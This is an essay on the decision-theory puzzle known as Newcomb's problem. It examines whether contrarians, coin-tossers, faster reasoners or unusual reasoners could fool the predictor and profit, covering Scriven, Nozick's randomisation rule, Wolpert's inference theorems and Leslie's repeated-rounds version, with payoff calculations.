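# Can the predictor in Newcomb's problem be fooled? Randomisers, out-thinkers and unusual reasoners

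## Newcomb's problem and what it means to fool the predictor

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they are unsure of the outcome. A predictor, which may be a being or a machine, has an excellent record of forecasting human choices. It lets someone take either one box or two, having already put money in the boxes or left it out based on what it expects that person to do. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 as a case in which two plausible principles of choice support opposite decisions. Philosophers have disagreed about it ever since.

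Much of that argument assumes a predictor that is usually right about whoever is choosing. Some choosers might fool it by tossing a coin, by working out the prediction and doing the opposite, or by thinking in a way the predictor has rarely encountered. Whether they would really fool it, and whether they would gain anything by doing so, depends on details that short statements of the problem leave open.

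### The boxes, the payoffs and the order of events

One box is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps the contents of whatever she takes.

In the version of the problem that the statistician Radford Neal analyses in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the predictor first examines the chooser, and it may also know something of her history. It then puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects her to one-box, and leaves the box empty if it expects her to two-box. Nobody can alter the contents after that. The chooser then deliberates, with pencil, paper and plenty of time, and is free to abandon any view she held earlier. She knows how the arrangement works and how good the predictor is, but she does not know the forecast. The timing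 matters because any thinking she did before the forecast might have influenced it. Neal also assumes that she cares only about the money and plays only once, so she has no reputation to build for a later round.

There are four possible outcomes, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out as follows:

| | Predictor expected one-boxing (opaque box full) | Predictor expected two-boxing (opaque box empty) |
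|---|---|---|
| Chooser takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Chooser takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The forecast is right in the top-left and bottom-right cells and wrong in the other two.

The predictor's accuracy, R, is the probability that its forecast is right, given the chooser's choice. It correctly forecasts a fraction R of the people who take one box and the same fraction of those who take both, though some philosophers allow a different accuracy for each group. An overall success rate would be a poor substitute. If 99 people in every 100 took both boxes, a predictor that forecast two-boxing for everybody would be right 99% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer.

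### What the two theories recommend

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act whose performance would lead one to expect the best outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The two usually agree, but disagreements arise when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between evidence and causation with a coin of unknown bias. Heads on one toss is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, but does not influence it.

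In Newcomb's problem, taking one box is a sign that the million is there. A follower of EDT therefore weights each outcome by its probability given the act:

One-boxing: R × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000

At R = 0.9, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The two values are equal when 2,000,000 × R = 1,001,000, which gives R = 0.5005. EDT favours one-boxing above that threshold, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. The threshold is this low because the prize in the opaque box is a thousand times the sum in the transparent one. If the prize were only ten times as large, the threshold would be 0.55.

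Nozick wanted a predictor "almost certain to be correct", and presumed that everyone would take both boxes if its accuracy were 0.6. EDT still favours one-boxing at that accuracy, with an expected payoff of $600,000 against $401,000 for taking both boxes. Neal suspects that many people would take only one box at 0.6, and points out that several philosophers have since used a predictor that is right 90% of the time.

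These calculations assume that R, the predictor's success rate with people in general, also applies to the chooser. She can use R only if she knows nothing about herself that should change her estimate of the chance that the predictor is right, given what she chooses. Neal makes this an explicit condition of the problem. A chooser with good reason to think she is harder to predict than other people cannot simply put 0.9 into the formula.

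A follower of CDT calculates differently. The boxes were prepared before she began to deliberate, so her choice cannot affect what is in them. Let q be her probability that the opaque box is full. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Since q is the same in both, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. The calculation does not use R, so CDT favours two-boxing however accurate the predictor is. Robert Stalnaker proposed this calculation in a 1972 letter, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed and published it in 1978.

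Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports CDT with an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wants the chooser to do well. Whether the box is empty or full, the friend will advise taking both boxes. The chooser knows this without hearing the advice, so she might as well follow it. One-boxers reply that they end up richer. Defenders of CDT answer that business-class passengers are also richer than economy passengers, but flying business class doesn't make anyone rich. They say one-boxers did well because the predictor had put a full box in front of them.

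### Errors that pay and errors that cost

The dispute between the two theories can stay open while one asks what different kinds of chooser would earn. Whatever the chooser's method, her average takings are

$1,000,000 × (probability that the opaque box is full) + $1,000 × (probability that she takes both boxes).

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, uses a formula of this kind to compare how much money a population would end up with if a policy-maker got all its members to adopt EDT or CDT, for instance through education. Suppose that people understand their situation correctly and that the predictor is good enough for EDT to favour one-boxing. The CDT population then earns more if switching from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast by less than the small sum divided by the large one, which is 0.001 for the usual amounts. If the switch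 always changes the forecast from one-boxing to two-boxing, the EDT population earns far more. A predictor with accuracy R for both populations would forecast two-boxing with probability R for the CDT population and 1 − R for the EDT population. The difference, 2R − 1, exceeds 0.001 exactly when R exceeds 0.5005, which is also the accuracy above which EDT favours one-boxing.

The two calculations give the same figure only if the predictor stays accurate when people change how they choose, which a good track record does not guarantee. A predictor that goes by age, sex and education may have done well only because people of different backgrounds tend to choose differently. If someone changes her mind about the problem, her age, sex and education stay the same, and so does the forecast. A predictor that can read eye movements, body language or neural activity is more likely to notice the change.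 It would help anyone who wants to fool the predictor to know how much the forecast would change if she chose differently.

An agent who makes the predictor wrong does not always profit from it. A two-boxer whom the predictor mistakes for a one-boxer collects $1,001,000, which is $1,000 more than a correctly predicted one-boxer gets. A one-boxer whom it mistakes for a two-boxer collects nothing, which is $1,000,000 less than a correctly predicted one-boxer gets.

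Imagine a chooser who can guarantee that the predictor will be wrong about her but can't control the direction of the mistake. If half of the mistakes go each way, she averages $500,500. If the predictor never misjudges a steady one-boxer, she could get almost twice as much by always taking one box. To do better than that, she would need more than 99.9% of the mistakes to be in her favour.

Here, an exploit is a way of choosing that makes the predictor err and pays the chooser more, on average, than steady one-boxing. Steady one-boxing is the standard of comparison because it earns more on average than steady two-boxing when R is above 0.5005. The definition uses average payoff because individual two-boxers can get lucky. At R = 0.9, one two-boxer in ten gets $1,001,000, but the average for two-boxers is only $101,000. Once the contents of the box are settled, two-boxing always pays $1,000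 more than one-boxing, as a follower of CDT may point out. That doesn't make it an exploit, because an exploit has to do well over the whole sequence, including the stage at which the predictor decides whether to put the million in.

An exploit can earn at most $1,001,000, the largest payoff in the table. Against a predictor that always recognises one-boxers, an exploiter can gain only the extra $1,000 in the transparent box. Against a predictor with R = 0.9, an exploiter could earn up to $101,000 more than steady one-boxers do on average, because they find the opaque box empty one time in ten and a successful exploiter never would. In 1977 the philosopher J. L. Mackie described the ideal candidate as a person who looks like a one-boxer, perhaps even starts out meaning to take one box, and changes his mind at the last minute.

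### Four kinds of chooser

Mackie's character needs a way to hide the change of mind from the predictor. Philosophers and computer scientists have considered several choosers who might manage this, or might not need to. The contrarian works out what the predictor must have forecast and then does something else. Scriven (1965) introduced this chooser in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, before Newcomb's problem was in print. The randomiser leaves the choice to a coin or a quantum device whose result the predictor cannot foresee, although it may well foresee that she will use one. A computer program with more computing power than its predictor can run the predictor's procedure and learn what is in the box before it chooses. Finally, a person who reasons in an unusual way may suspect that the predictor's record with other people is weak evidence about her own case. This is easier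 to suspect when the predictor is wrong about one person in ten than when it is wrong about one in ten thousand.

For each kind of chooser, one can ask whether the chooser can make the predictor err, whether the chooser profits from the error, and whether the problem as stated allows such a chooser. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

A contrarian may not be able to make the predictor err. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that the contrarian and his predictor may not both be able to finish their calculations, since each has to allow for the other's work. Even if the contrarian succeeds, he does not always gain by it in Newcomb's problem, where the payoff is in dollars. Scriven was describing someone who values surprising the predictor above any difference between the options. A contrarian who discovers a forecast of one-boxing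 takes both boxes and earns $1,001,000, but one who discovers a forecast of two-boxing and defies it by taking only one box gets nothing.

A randomiser's payoff also depends on how the predictor fills the opaque box when it expects the chooser to toss a coin, which the four cells of the table don't show. Under Nozick's own filling rule, the predictor leaves the box empty. Sjölander notes that the comparison between EDT and CDT covers only theories that prescribe the same definite act for everyone, and that a theory that tells people to randomise could still do better.

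Whether the problem allows such choosers depends on what one takes the predictor's reliability to imply. Scott Aaronson's blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* gives the nickname "Wittgensteins" to people who reject the set-up as contradictory because they think nobody could make a real choice if such a predictor existed. Terence Horgan takes a less drastic position. He argues that in the version with an infallible predictor, the chooser knows that she will act as predicted, without relying on any evidence about which act she will perform. She can take either one box or two, but she cannot falsify the forecast. On this reading, the description of the case already rules out fooling the predictor. The blog essay *against newcomb* (2025) sets out Horgan's argument and rejects its premise. It argues that to know that forecast and act will match, a person must either know both of them or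 know of some mechanism that ties them together, and that a mechanism that leaves her deliberation free to go either way cannot give her that knowledge in advance.

José Luis Bermúdez sets a weaker requirement than infallibility. One of his five conditions for a Newcomb problem, listed in the same essay, is that the prediction must depend probabilistically on the choice even though the choice has no causal influence on it. By this definition, a chooser who broke that dependence would be facing a different problem. Neal is more lenient, holding that a Newcomb problem can still be valid when a few unusual people fail to meet its conditions, provided that the conditions hold for people who follow the decision procedures the problem is meant to test. Someone could therefore exploit the predictor in a valid Newcomb problem, as long as such people are rare and she is not simply doing what EDT or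 CDT recommends.

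## From 1965: choosers who work out the prediction and do the opposite

Scriven got the idea of the contrarian from opinion polls. A published forecast can defeat itself if the people who hear it change what they do, and one of his examples was George Gallup's forecast that Dewey would win the American presidency. An unpublished forecast can defeat itself too. An insurer who refuses to cover a driver with a bad record shows that he expects the driver to have another accident, and the driver may take more care as a result. Someone clever enough might work out the forecast without any hint. Philosophers were debating the idea before Scriven's paper was published. *On an Example of Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1964) contains comments that a respondent gave at a conference in May 1963.

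### Scriven's proof

The proof rests on three assumptions:

1. The contrarian chooses rationally between two or more options, and could take any of them.
2. He cares more about surprising the predictor than about any difference between the options.
3. He knows what information the predictor is using, and can work out what it implies about his choice before he has to choose. This information includes any general laws the predictor relies on, as well as facts about him.

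Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the contrarian will take option A. A rational predictor then forecasts A. The contrarian has the same information, so he works out the same forecast before he chooses. He wants to falsify it, so he takes something else, which contradicts the supposition. Scriven concluded that the information must imply either a false forecast or none, so the predictor cannot rationally infer the choice from it. Giving the predictor more information doesn't help if the contrarian gets it too.

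One objection is that the contrarian is easy to predict, because he always does the opposite of what the predictor expects. Scriven answered that an onlooker learns very little from "not A" when there are many options. This answer is weaker in Newcomb's problem, where there are only two options and "not one-boxing" means two-boxing, so an onlooker who knew the forecast could say exactly what the contrarian would do. The contrarian might want to defy the onlooker as well, but Scriven noted that a contrarian can falsify at most one fewer predictors than he has options. With two options he can falsify only one, so if two predictors disagree about him, one of them will be right.

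Scriven also excluded guesses, since his proof concerns forecasts that a predictor has grounds to trust. Guesses are harder to exclude in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor must either put the million in the box or leave it out, even if its calculations reach no answer, and it can do either on a guess.

Scriven proposed an experiment to show that people can defy forecasts. A predictor announces whether a person will turn his head left or right, and the person turns it the other way. Even if the predictor is only guessing, each guess has a one in two chance of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have forecast. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024. This is good evidence that a person can defy an announced forecast, but no evidence that he can work out an unannounced one, as the third assumption requires.

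### Whether both sides can finish calculating

Lewis and Richardson challenged that assumption. The predictor's failure is interesting only if the predictor is as good as any predictor could be, so it must have perfect information, make no errors and have enough computing power to reach a forecast. The contrarian needs all this too in order to work out the forecast. But the amount of calculation each needs depends on how much the other does. Scriven assumed that some pair of amounts would be enough for both. Lewis and Richardson called this the Compatibility Premise and found no reason to accept it.

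The premise can fail if, for example, each side can find out what the other will do only by following the other's calculation step by step. For both to finish, each would need more steps than the other. If the contrarian has time for 1,000 steps, a predictor with 2,000 can follow him to the end and see what he does when his time runs out. The contrarian cannot copy a 2,000-step calculation in 1,000 steps, so he never learns the forecast. If he has 3,000 steps instead, he can copy the predictor's calculation, but the predictor can no longer follow all of his.

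The predictor could use a simple method that looks only at age and education. It may then finish in ten steps, and a contrarian with the same records can easily repeat those steps and do the opposite. Both finish, but the forecast is false. This shows only that age and education are a poor guide to contrarians. Suppose instead that the predictor's method never leads from true information to a false forecast. That predictor could not finish against a contrarian who was sure to finish copying it, because its forecast would have to be both true and false.

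Lewis and Richardson accepted part of Scriven's conclusion, that for any given predictor there could be a contrarian whom it cannot predict. Scriven also wanted a single contrarian whom no possible predictor could predict. That doesn't follow, because for any given contrarian there could also be a predictor with enough computing power to predict him. Letting the contrarian calculate for as long as he likes would not help, because the predictor could be given the same freedom and then neither would ever stop calculating.

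In Newcomb's problem, the predictor must finish before the boxes are closed, while the chooser in Neal's version has ample time afterwards. The extra time favours the contrarian. However, he has only pencil and paper, and he can't work out the results of the predictor's examination however long he has.

### When the chooser can see the forecast

The difficulty about computing power disappears if somebody tells the contrarian the prediction. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) reconstructs Scriven's argument as follows. Let P be the prediction and A the later action, each either 0 or 1. The predictor succeeds if P = A, but the contrarian sees P and makes sure that A = not-P. Success would therefore require P = not-P, which is impossible. Extra speed doesn't help the predictor, because it must commit itself at a fixed time that leaves the contrarian long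 enough to react.

Rummens and Cuypers presented this as an answer to Lewis and Richardson. It succeeds when the contrarian can see the forecast, but if he has to reconstruct it, he still needs enough time and computing power. Ismael (2019) draws much the same distinction in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*. Scriven's version raises questions about who calculates faster, whereas the revealed version requires only that the forecast reach the contrarian before he acts.

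Her contrarian is a box with a red light and a green light. It receives a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one. Almost anyone could build such a device, so defying a forecast takes no special human freedom. Some philosophers have still used the paradox to defend compatibilism, the view that free will can exist in a world where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Syrakos (2024) rejects this use of the paradox in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*.

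The predictor can fail even when it knows what the contrarian will do. Rummens and Cuypers suppose that a predictor prints 0 by default when it can find no correct answer. Everyone, including the predictor, can then know that the contrarian will choose 1, but the predictor cannot print 1 because he would respond by choosing 0. Scriven was therefore wrong to conclude that the information itself implies no true forecast. It may imply one that the predictor can't reveal without making it false. An observer outside the universe could make the correct forecast, since nothing inside would react to it. In practice, an onlooker would only need to keep her forecast where the contrarian cannot find it.

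Philosophers disagree about whether the paradox needs further explanation. Ismael argues that a perfect predictor would need to know the total state of the world at an earlier time, and that nothing inside the universe can know this. Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think the story is simply incoherent. They compare it to someone correctly predicting that you will have eggs for breakfast and thereby causing you to choose something else. Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, agrees that the encounter is logically impossible but wants to know why. He points out a parallel with Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. The proof also uses a machine that does the opposite of what it is told it will do. Dorst mentions that Gijsbers considers the parallel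 relevant to solving the paradox.

Garrett and Joaquin's answer is enough for Newcomb's problem. No perfect predictor can show its forecast to someone who reliably does the opposite of what is forecast. A predictor that is right about most people can exist, but it will be wrong about this person.

### What Wolpert's theorem implies

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, showed more generally that no device can be guaranteed to predict everything, even in a universe without chance or chaos. This can look like a proof that every predictor can be fooled. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, proves the 2007 result in only a few lines.

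He describes a predictor by two functions of u, the whole history of the universe. X(u) is how the predictor is set up, including the question it considers, and Y(u) is its answer, +1 for yes or −1 for no. The predictor "infers" a quantity if, for each value the quantity could have, some set-up guarantees that the predictor correctly answers whether the quantity has that value. The theorem is that every predictor fails to infer at least one quantity.

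We can prove this by taking the predictor's own answer, Y, as the quantity and asking whether Y is −1, which means asking the predictor whether its answer to this question will be no. If it answers no, the correct answer is yes, and vice versa. A correct answer would have to satisfy Y = −Y, which neither +1 nor −1 does, so the predictor can't answer correctly even with faster computers and better physics.

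The theorem rules out a predictor that is guaranteed to be right about everything. A Newcomb predictor only has to forecast whether people will take one box or two. The theorem sets no minimum error rate for that forecast, so it is compatible with an accuracy of 90%, 99.99% or even 100% when the forecast is hidden. The theorem does apply to the choice of boxes if the chooser always does the opposite of the predictor's answer, as Ismael's device does with its lights. Even then, a second predictor may be able to infer what the first cannot.

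A second theorem of Wolpert's is closer to the contest between Scriven's contrarian and his predictor. If two devices can be set up independently, they cannot both infer each other's answers. So if a contrarian could always infer the forecast, the predictor could not always infer the contrarian's conclusions. Unlike Lewis and Richardson's reply, this result doesn't depend on limited computing power. But it leaves open which of the two, if either, will win.

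Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, acknowledge that the first theorem does not resolve Newcomb's problem, and propose instead that one-boxers and two-boxers play different games. In the one-boxer's game, the predictor sets the probability of each forecast given the choice. In the two-boxer's game, the chooser acts independently of the forecast. Wolpert and Benford show that the two descriptions conflict. Neal objects that the second description leaves out the predictor's skill, which defines the problem. He adds that a forecast can be correlated with a choice without either causing the other. If he is right, a chooser cannot escape the predictor just by declaring her choice independent of the forecast.

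### The contrarian and the transparent boxes

Suppose now that both boxes are transparent. In the version that Schwarz describes, the predictor fills the second box by the usual rule, so the chooser can read the forecast by looking. She can plan a response to each sight, which gives four possible plans:

| Plan | Payoff if the second box is full | Payoff if it is empty | Forecasts that would come true |
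|---|---|---|---|
| Always take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | One-boxing only |
| Always take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | Two-boxing only |
| Contrarian: both if full, one if empty | $1,001,000 | $0 | Neither |
| Fatalist: one if full, both if empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Either |

Rummens and Cuypers call someone a "fatalist" if he fulfils whatever forecast he sees. For him, the equation P = not-P becomes P = P, which is true for both values of P. Either forecast would be correct, so the predictor cannot be wrong, but the fatalist leaves with $1,000 or $1,000,000 depending on which one it makes.

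The predictor cannot be right about a contrarian. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem* notes that no predictor could therefore apply the rule correctly to every possible chooser. To exploit the predictor, though, the contrarian must also profit from its errors, which he does only when he finds the box full. To earn more on average than a steady one-boxer whom the predictor always recognises, he would need to find it full more than 99.9% of the time. If the predictor recognises only 90% of one-boxers, that threshold falls to 89.9%.

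Being a contrarian doesn't make the predictor fill the box. Either forecast would be false, so the predictor's accuracy gives it no reason to prefer one to the other. If the predictor tosses a coin, the contrarian averages $500,500, half of the $1,001,000. If it leaves the box empty whenever it can find no true forecast, he takes only that box and gets nothing.

His plan also wastes money. When the second box is full, he takes both boxes and earns the same as someone who always takes both would with the same boxes. When it is empty, he earns $1,000 less than that person because he gives up the $1,000 to prove the predictor wrong. To defy a forecast of two-boxing, he must think that surprising the predictor is worth more than $1,000. Neal rules out this motive by assuming that choosers care only about money.

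Other writers avoid the impossible forecast by changing the rule for filling the box. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the predictor puts the million in the box if and only if it forecasts that the chooser would take one box on seeing it there. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses essentially the same rule. The predictor then has to forecast only what the chooser would do in front of a full box, not what she will actually do, and a correct forecast of that exists for all four plans.

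If the predictor is right, the steady one-boxer and the fatalist each receive $1,000,000, and the steady two-boxer receives $1,000. The contrarian would take both boxes if the second were full, so the predictor leaves it empty. He then takes only the empty box and gets nothing, the worst result of the four. He has not fooled the predictor, because the prediction was about what he would do if the box were full, and he never saw it full.

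The fatalist has a small advantage under this rule if the predictor sometimes errs. At 90% accuracy, a steady one-boxer averages $900,000. The fatalist averages $900,100, because he takes the $1,000 when the predictor misjudges him.

This rule also makes some errors hard to detect. Arbital describes a predictor whose record consists of people who saw a full box and took only that one. Some of the people who saw an empty box protested that they would have taken only the full box if they had seen one. Their behaviour with the empty box can't show whether this is true. Arbital thinks they were probably wrong about themselves, given the predictor's success in the cases that can be checked.

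### When the forecast is hidden

In the standard problem, the second box is opaque, so the contrarian can't see the forecast and react to it. The equation P = not-P therefore doesn't arise, and the predictor can be right about him. To bring it back, he would have to work out the forecast from the predictor's information and method.

Neal allows choosers to know something about the predictor's method. But a contrarian who used that knowledge to work out the prediction would know which choice would make the predictor wrong, so he would no longer meet Neal's condition on what choosers may know about their own predictability. He would in effect be looking into a transparent box, with the payoffs in the table above.

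He may also get the reconstruction wrong. Scriven recognised that a predictor can succeed against a contrarian who is mistaken about its information, if the information he attributes to it points to a definite forecast and the predictor can foresee how he will respond. In Newcomb's problem, if he wrongly concludes that the predictor expects one-boxing, he defiantly takes both boxes, as predicted, and gets $1,000. If he wrongly concludes that it expects two-boxing, he defiantly takes only the opaque box, again as predicted, and gets $1,000,000. He would have got nothing if he had correctly detected a forecast of two-boxing and defied it, even though he would then have fooled the predictor.

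Scriven expected that in a long contest, such as a war, the contrarian would discover his mistakes when the predictor acted on its forecasts, and would correct them. Newcomb's problem is played once, so the contrarian has no chance to learn. Scriven also suggested that a contrarian in doubt choose at random, which requires no knowledge of the forecast.

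## From 1969: rules that deny the prize to people who randomise

A chooser who tosses a coin doesn't have to see the forecast or work it out. Nozick already covered this case in the first endnote of his 1969 paper, which says that the being leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the chooser to "consciously randomize" her choice. His two examples are flipping a coin and choosing according to whether the next object she happens to see is blue. The endnote is a single sentence and gives no reason for the rule.

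### What a foreseen coin toss pays

Let p be the probability that a randomising chooser ends up one-boxing. If the being foresees that she will randomise, the million is not there. She gets $1,000 when she takes both boxes and nothing when she takes one, so her average is

$1,000 × (1 − p).

Someone who decides by tossing a fair coin gets $500 on average, half of what a correctly predicted two-boxer gets. The more likely a randomiser is to take one box, the less she gets on average. Suppose she tosses a coin ten times and takes both boxes only if it lands heads every time. She then takes one box in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 and averages about 98 cents. If she had taken one box without randomising, she would have received the million.

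The being only has to notice that she plans to use a coin, not predict how it will land. In effect, Nozick gave the being a third possible forecast, that the person will randomise, and it can get this one right. With only the two usual forecasts, it would be wrong about half of the people who toss a fair coin whose outcome it can't foresee. Its overall success rate could then reach 90% only if no more than one person in five tossed a coin, and 99.99% only if no more than one in 5,000 did. With the third forecast, it can keep a perfect record however many people toss coins. It is no better than before at predicting how coins will land, but people who use them are now denied the prize.

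A coin-tosser can still profit if the being overlooks her plan. Say it notices the plan with probability d and otherwise mistakes her for a one-boxer. With a fair coin she averages

(1 − d) × $1,000,000 + $500.

She earns more on average than a steady one-boxer whom the being always recognises only if d is below 0.0005, so the being would have to miss her plan more than 99.95% of the time. If the being recognises only 90% of one-boxers, d has to be below 0.1005. Even then, her advantage comes from hiding her plan, because a plan to take both boxes, if she could hide it equally well, would earn her $500 more on average than the coin does.

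### Gardner's columns and the versions that followed

Martin Gardner introduced the problem to a wide audience in July 1973, in his Mathematical Games column in *Scientific American*. He kept Nozick's rule, in brackets, and explained its purpose. He wrote that flipping a coin is clearly not to your advantage, "so that you must decide on your own".

The column drew many letters. Gardner gave his space in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974) to Nozick, who had gone through more than 650 pages of them. According to Wolpert and Benford (2010), Gardner said after this second column that the paradox had generated more mail than any other.

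Nozick reworded the rule when he restated the problem for the magazine. The being now withheld the money from anyone it expected to base her choice on "some random event". The new wording matters for mental randomising, which means choosing by a fact one has not yet worked out. In an example of Neal's, a person takes one box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. The 1969 rule applies to her because she is consciously randomising, but the new one may not, because the sum was fixed when she got the number and is hardly a random event.

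Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. Thirteen readers thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four argued that the predictor could not exist, and five recommended cheating. In his account of the letters, Nozick mentions nobody who wanted to toss a coin, perhaps because the rule had already made that pointless. But several readers tried to outwit the predictor in other ways. The magazine editor Robert Pitkin imagined a man who scans the boxes with a device and never opens an empty one, a choice that the predictor had not anticipated. Nozick asked what would stop the predictor from anticipating it. Others hoped to start as one-boxers and change their minds at the last minute, but Nozick replied that they gave the predictor "too little credit".

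He trusted the being to foresee a planned trick or a late change of mind, presumably because the causes are already there in the person. But he never suggested that it would foresee how a coin would fall, and relied instead on the rule that it leaves the box empty if it predicts that someone will randomise. In another letter, the physicist George Fredericks objected that the being could not know about every light signal that would reach the chooser's eyes before she chose, unless it could gather information faster than light. Someone who bases her choice on whether the next object she sees is blue takes advantage of this limit. Nozick's rule is safer against this objection because the being only has to know that she will let what she sees decide, not what she will see.

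Isaac Asimov wrote that he would take both boxes without hesitation, as a gesture in favour of free will. If God had foreseen this, Asimov would lose a million dollars. If God had not, Asimov would have the money and proof that God is not all-knowing. Nozick remarked that nobody had made the corresponding case for taking one box, which yields either a million dollars or proof that the being can err. Someone who only wants to see the predictor fail therefore has no reason to prefer two boxes to one.

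Some later statements of the problem leave the rule out. The 2010 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory covers only forecasts of one-boxing and two-boxing. *Newcomb's Paradox*, a Weber State University class handout, has Gardner's labels for the boxes and his suggestion that the being might be God, a superior intelligence or a supercomputer, but it lacks his sentence about coins. A reader of either version cannot work out what a coin toss would earn.

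Other versions cover randomisers without mentioning them. In MathWorld's *Newcomb's Paradox*, the predictor has filled the box if it predicted one-boxing and "has left it empty otherwise". LessWrong Wiki's *Newcomb's problem* also uses the word "otherwise". A predictor that expects a fair coin toss does not expect one-boxing, so on this wording it leaves the box empty, as Nozick's being would. Lopsided odds are harder to classify. If the predictor knows that someone has a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of one-boxing, it could reasonably be said to predict one-boxing, and it would then fill the box. The woman with ten coin tosses would get almost nothing under Nozick's rule and about a million dollars under this reading of "otherwise".

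### Other ways to deal with the coin

A problem can make room for randomisers without taking the prize from them. Two alternatives give the predictor different instructions or different powers:

| Rule | What the predictor must foresee | Opaque box for someone who tosses a fair coin | Her average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's rule | That she will use a coin | Always empty | $500 |
| Foreseen coin | How the coin will land | Full when the coin will tell her to take one box | $500,500 |
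| Proportional filling | The odds she will use | Full half of the time, whatever the coin does | $500,500 |

Gardner's first column contains the rule against coins, but it also contains an example in which the being foresees a random choice. A player faces a hundred little boxes, each with a $10 bill inside. If the being expects him to take them all, it adds nothing. If it expects him to take only one, perhaps at random, it puts a large diamond in that box. When the pick is random, the being must know in advance how it will turn out. Gardner thought that variations like this added nothing essentially new, but this one makes a large difference to a randomiser because the being now rewards a random pick.

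Neal suggests that a predictor might manage this by simulating a person's thoughts in detail, which would require simulating her surroundings too, perhaps including any coin she flipped. He considers such a predictor far-fetched at present. A randomiser facing it would receive $1,000,000 whenever the coin came up for one box and $1,000 whenever it came up for both. She could not make the predictor err, and she would earn more the more often she took one box.

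If the coin landed on the side for one-boxing, however, she could infer that the million was in the box, but only if she was going to obey the coin. She might then be tempted to take the other box too, but if she were the kind of person who would do that, the predictor would have foreseen it and left the million out.

Under proportional filling, an idea Neal attributes to Scott Aaronson, a predictor that expects someone to one-box with probability p puts the million in the box with probability p. This requires less of the predictor, because it doesn't need to know how the coin will land. Small departures from steady one-boxing then cost little, and the woman with ten coin tosses would lose less than $1,000 on average by using them. EDT recommends setting p to 1 and CDT recommends 0, so the two theories still disagree. However, the predictor is right about a fair-coin tosser only half the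 time, which is hard to reconcile with calling it reliable.

### Leslie's 20,000 rounds

Nozick's rule and both of the alternatives are stipulations that the chooser has to take on trust. Leslie's *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991) gives the chooser evidence instead. The player has already faced the boxes 20,000 times, each time deciding at the last moment, "often as randomly as I could". In the opaque box he always found a message signed by a Professor Laplace, correctly stating that he had predicted the player's choice. The million was there whenever the player had opened only that box, and never when he had opened both.

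Leslie didn't say how many of the choices were attempts at randomness, but a small number would be enough to impress the player. If 100 of them had been as unpredictable as fair coin tosses, the professor would have had about a 1 in 10^30 chance of getting them all right by luck. The player therefore has excellent evidence that the professor can foresee whatever the player does when trying to choose at random.

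In Leslie's explanation, the universe is deterministic and the professor has a computer model of the player that runs faster than the player does. The model has to include the player's surroundings, since trivial stimuli could influence an attempt to choose at random. By the time the player chooses, the model has already made the same choice. The player does not cause the model's choice, but Leslie says that he "quasi-causes" it, meaning that by deciding to take one box, he can make certain that the model has already taken one box. Leslie concludes that the player should leave the transparent box alone. He admits that such a model would be extraordinarily hard to produce, and that chaos and quantum physics might prevent it.

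This is the only one of the four approaches that gives the chooser a reason to believe that randomising won't help her. But a record covers only the methods that people have tried. "As randomly as I could" may mean only that the player acted on sudden whims. If he arrived for round 20,001 with a device that depended on radioactive decay, he could infer little from his earlier rounds about whether the professor could foresee its output. Leslie's player also breaks Neal's condition that each person plays only once. The professor has had thousands of rounds to study him, and if the player one-boxed in half of them, the player has already won $10 billion.

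Imperfect records are harder to interpret. Leslie thought that one-boxing would still be sensible if the professor's computer were right only 92% of the time, and that it made no important difference whether the errors came from an irregular electricity supply or a crude model of the player. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $920,000 at 92% accuracy and two-boxing is worth $81,000. But a professor who could predict every ordinary decision and no coin tosses would also be right about 92% of the time if 16% of the choices depended on a fair coin. He would always be right about players who didn't use a coin, but only half the time about those who did.

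### Whether the rule is arbitrary

Neal calls Nozick's rule "an unmotivated restriction". He compares it to a version of the problem in which the predictor leaves the box empty if the chooser uses logarithms at any point in her reasoning. He thinks everyone would find that odd, and excluding a strategy that people commonly use in games seems just as odd to him. Nozick had no general objection to using a coin to choose. In another endnote to the same paper, he imagined a man who is indifferent between two actions because both lead to the same outcome, and who flips a coin to decide.

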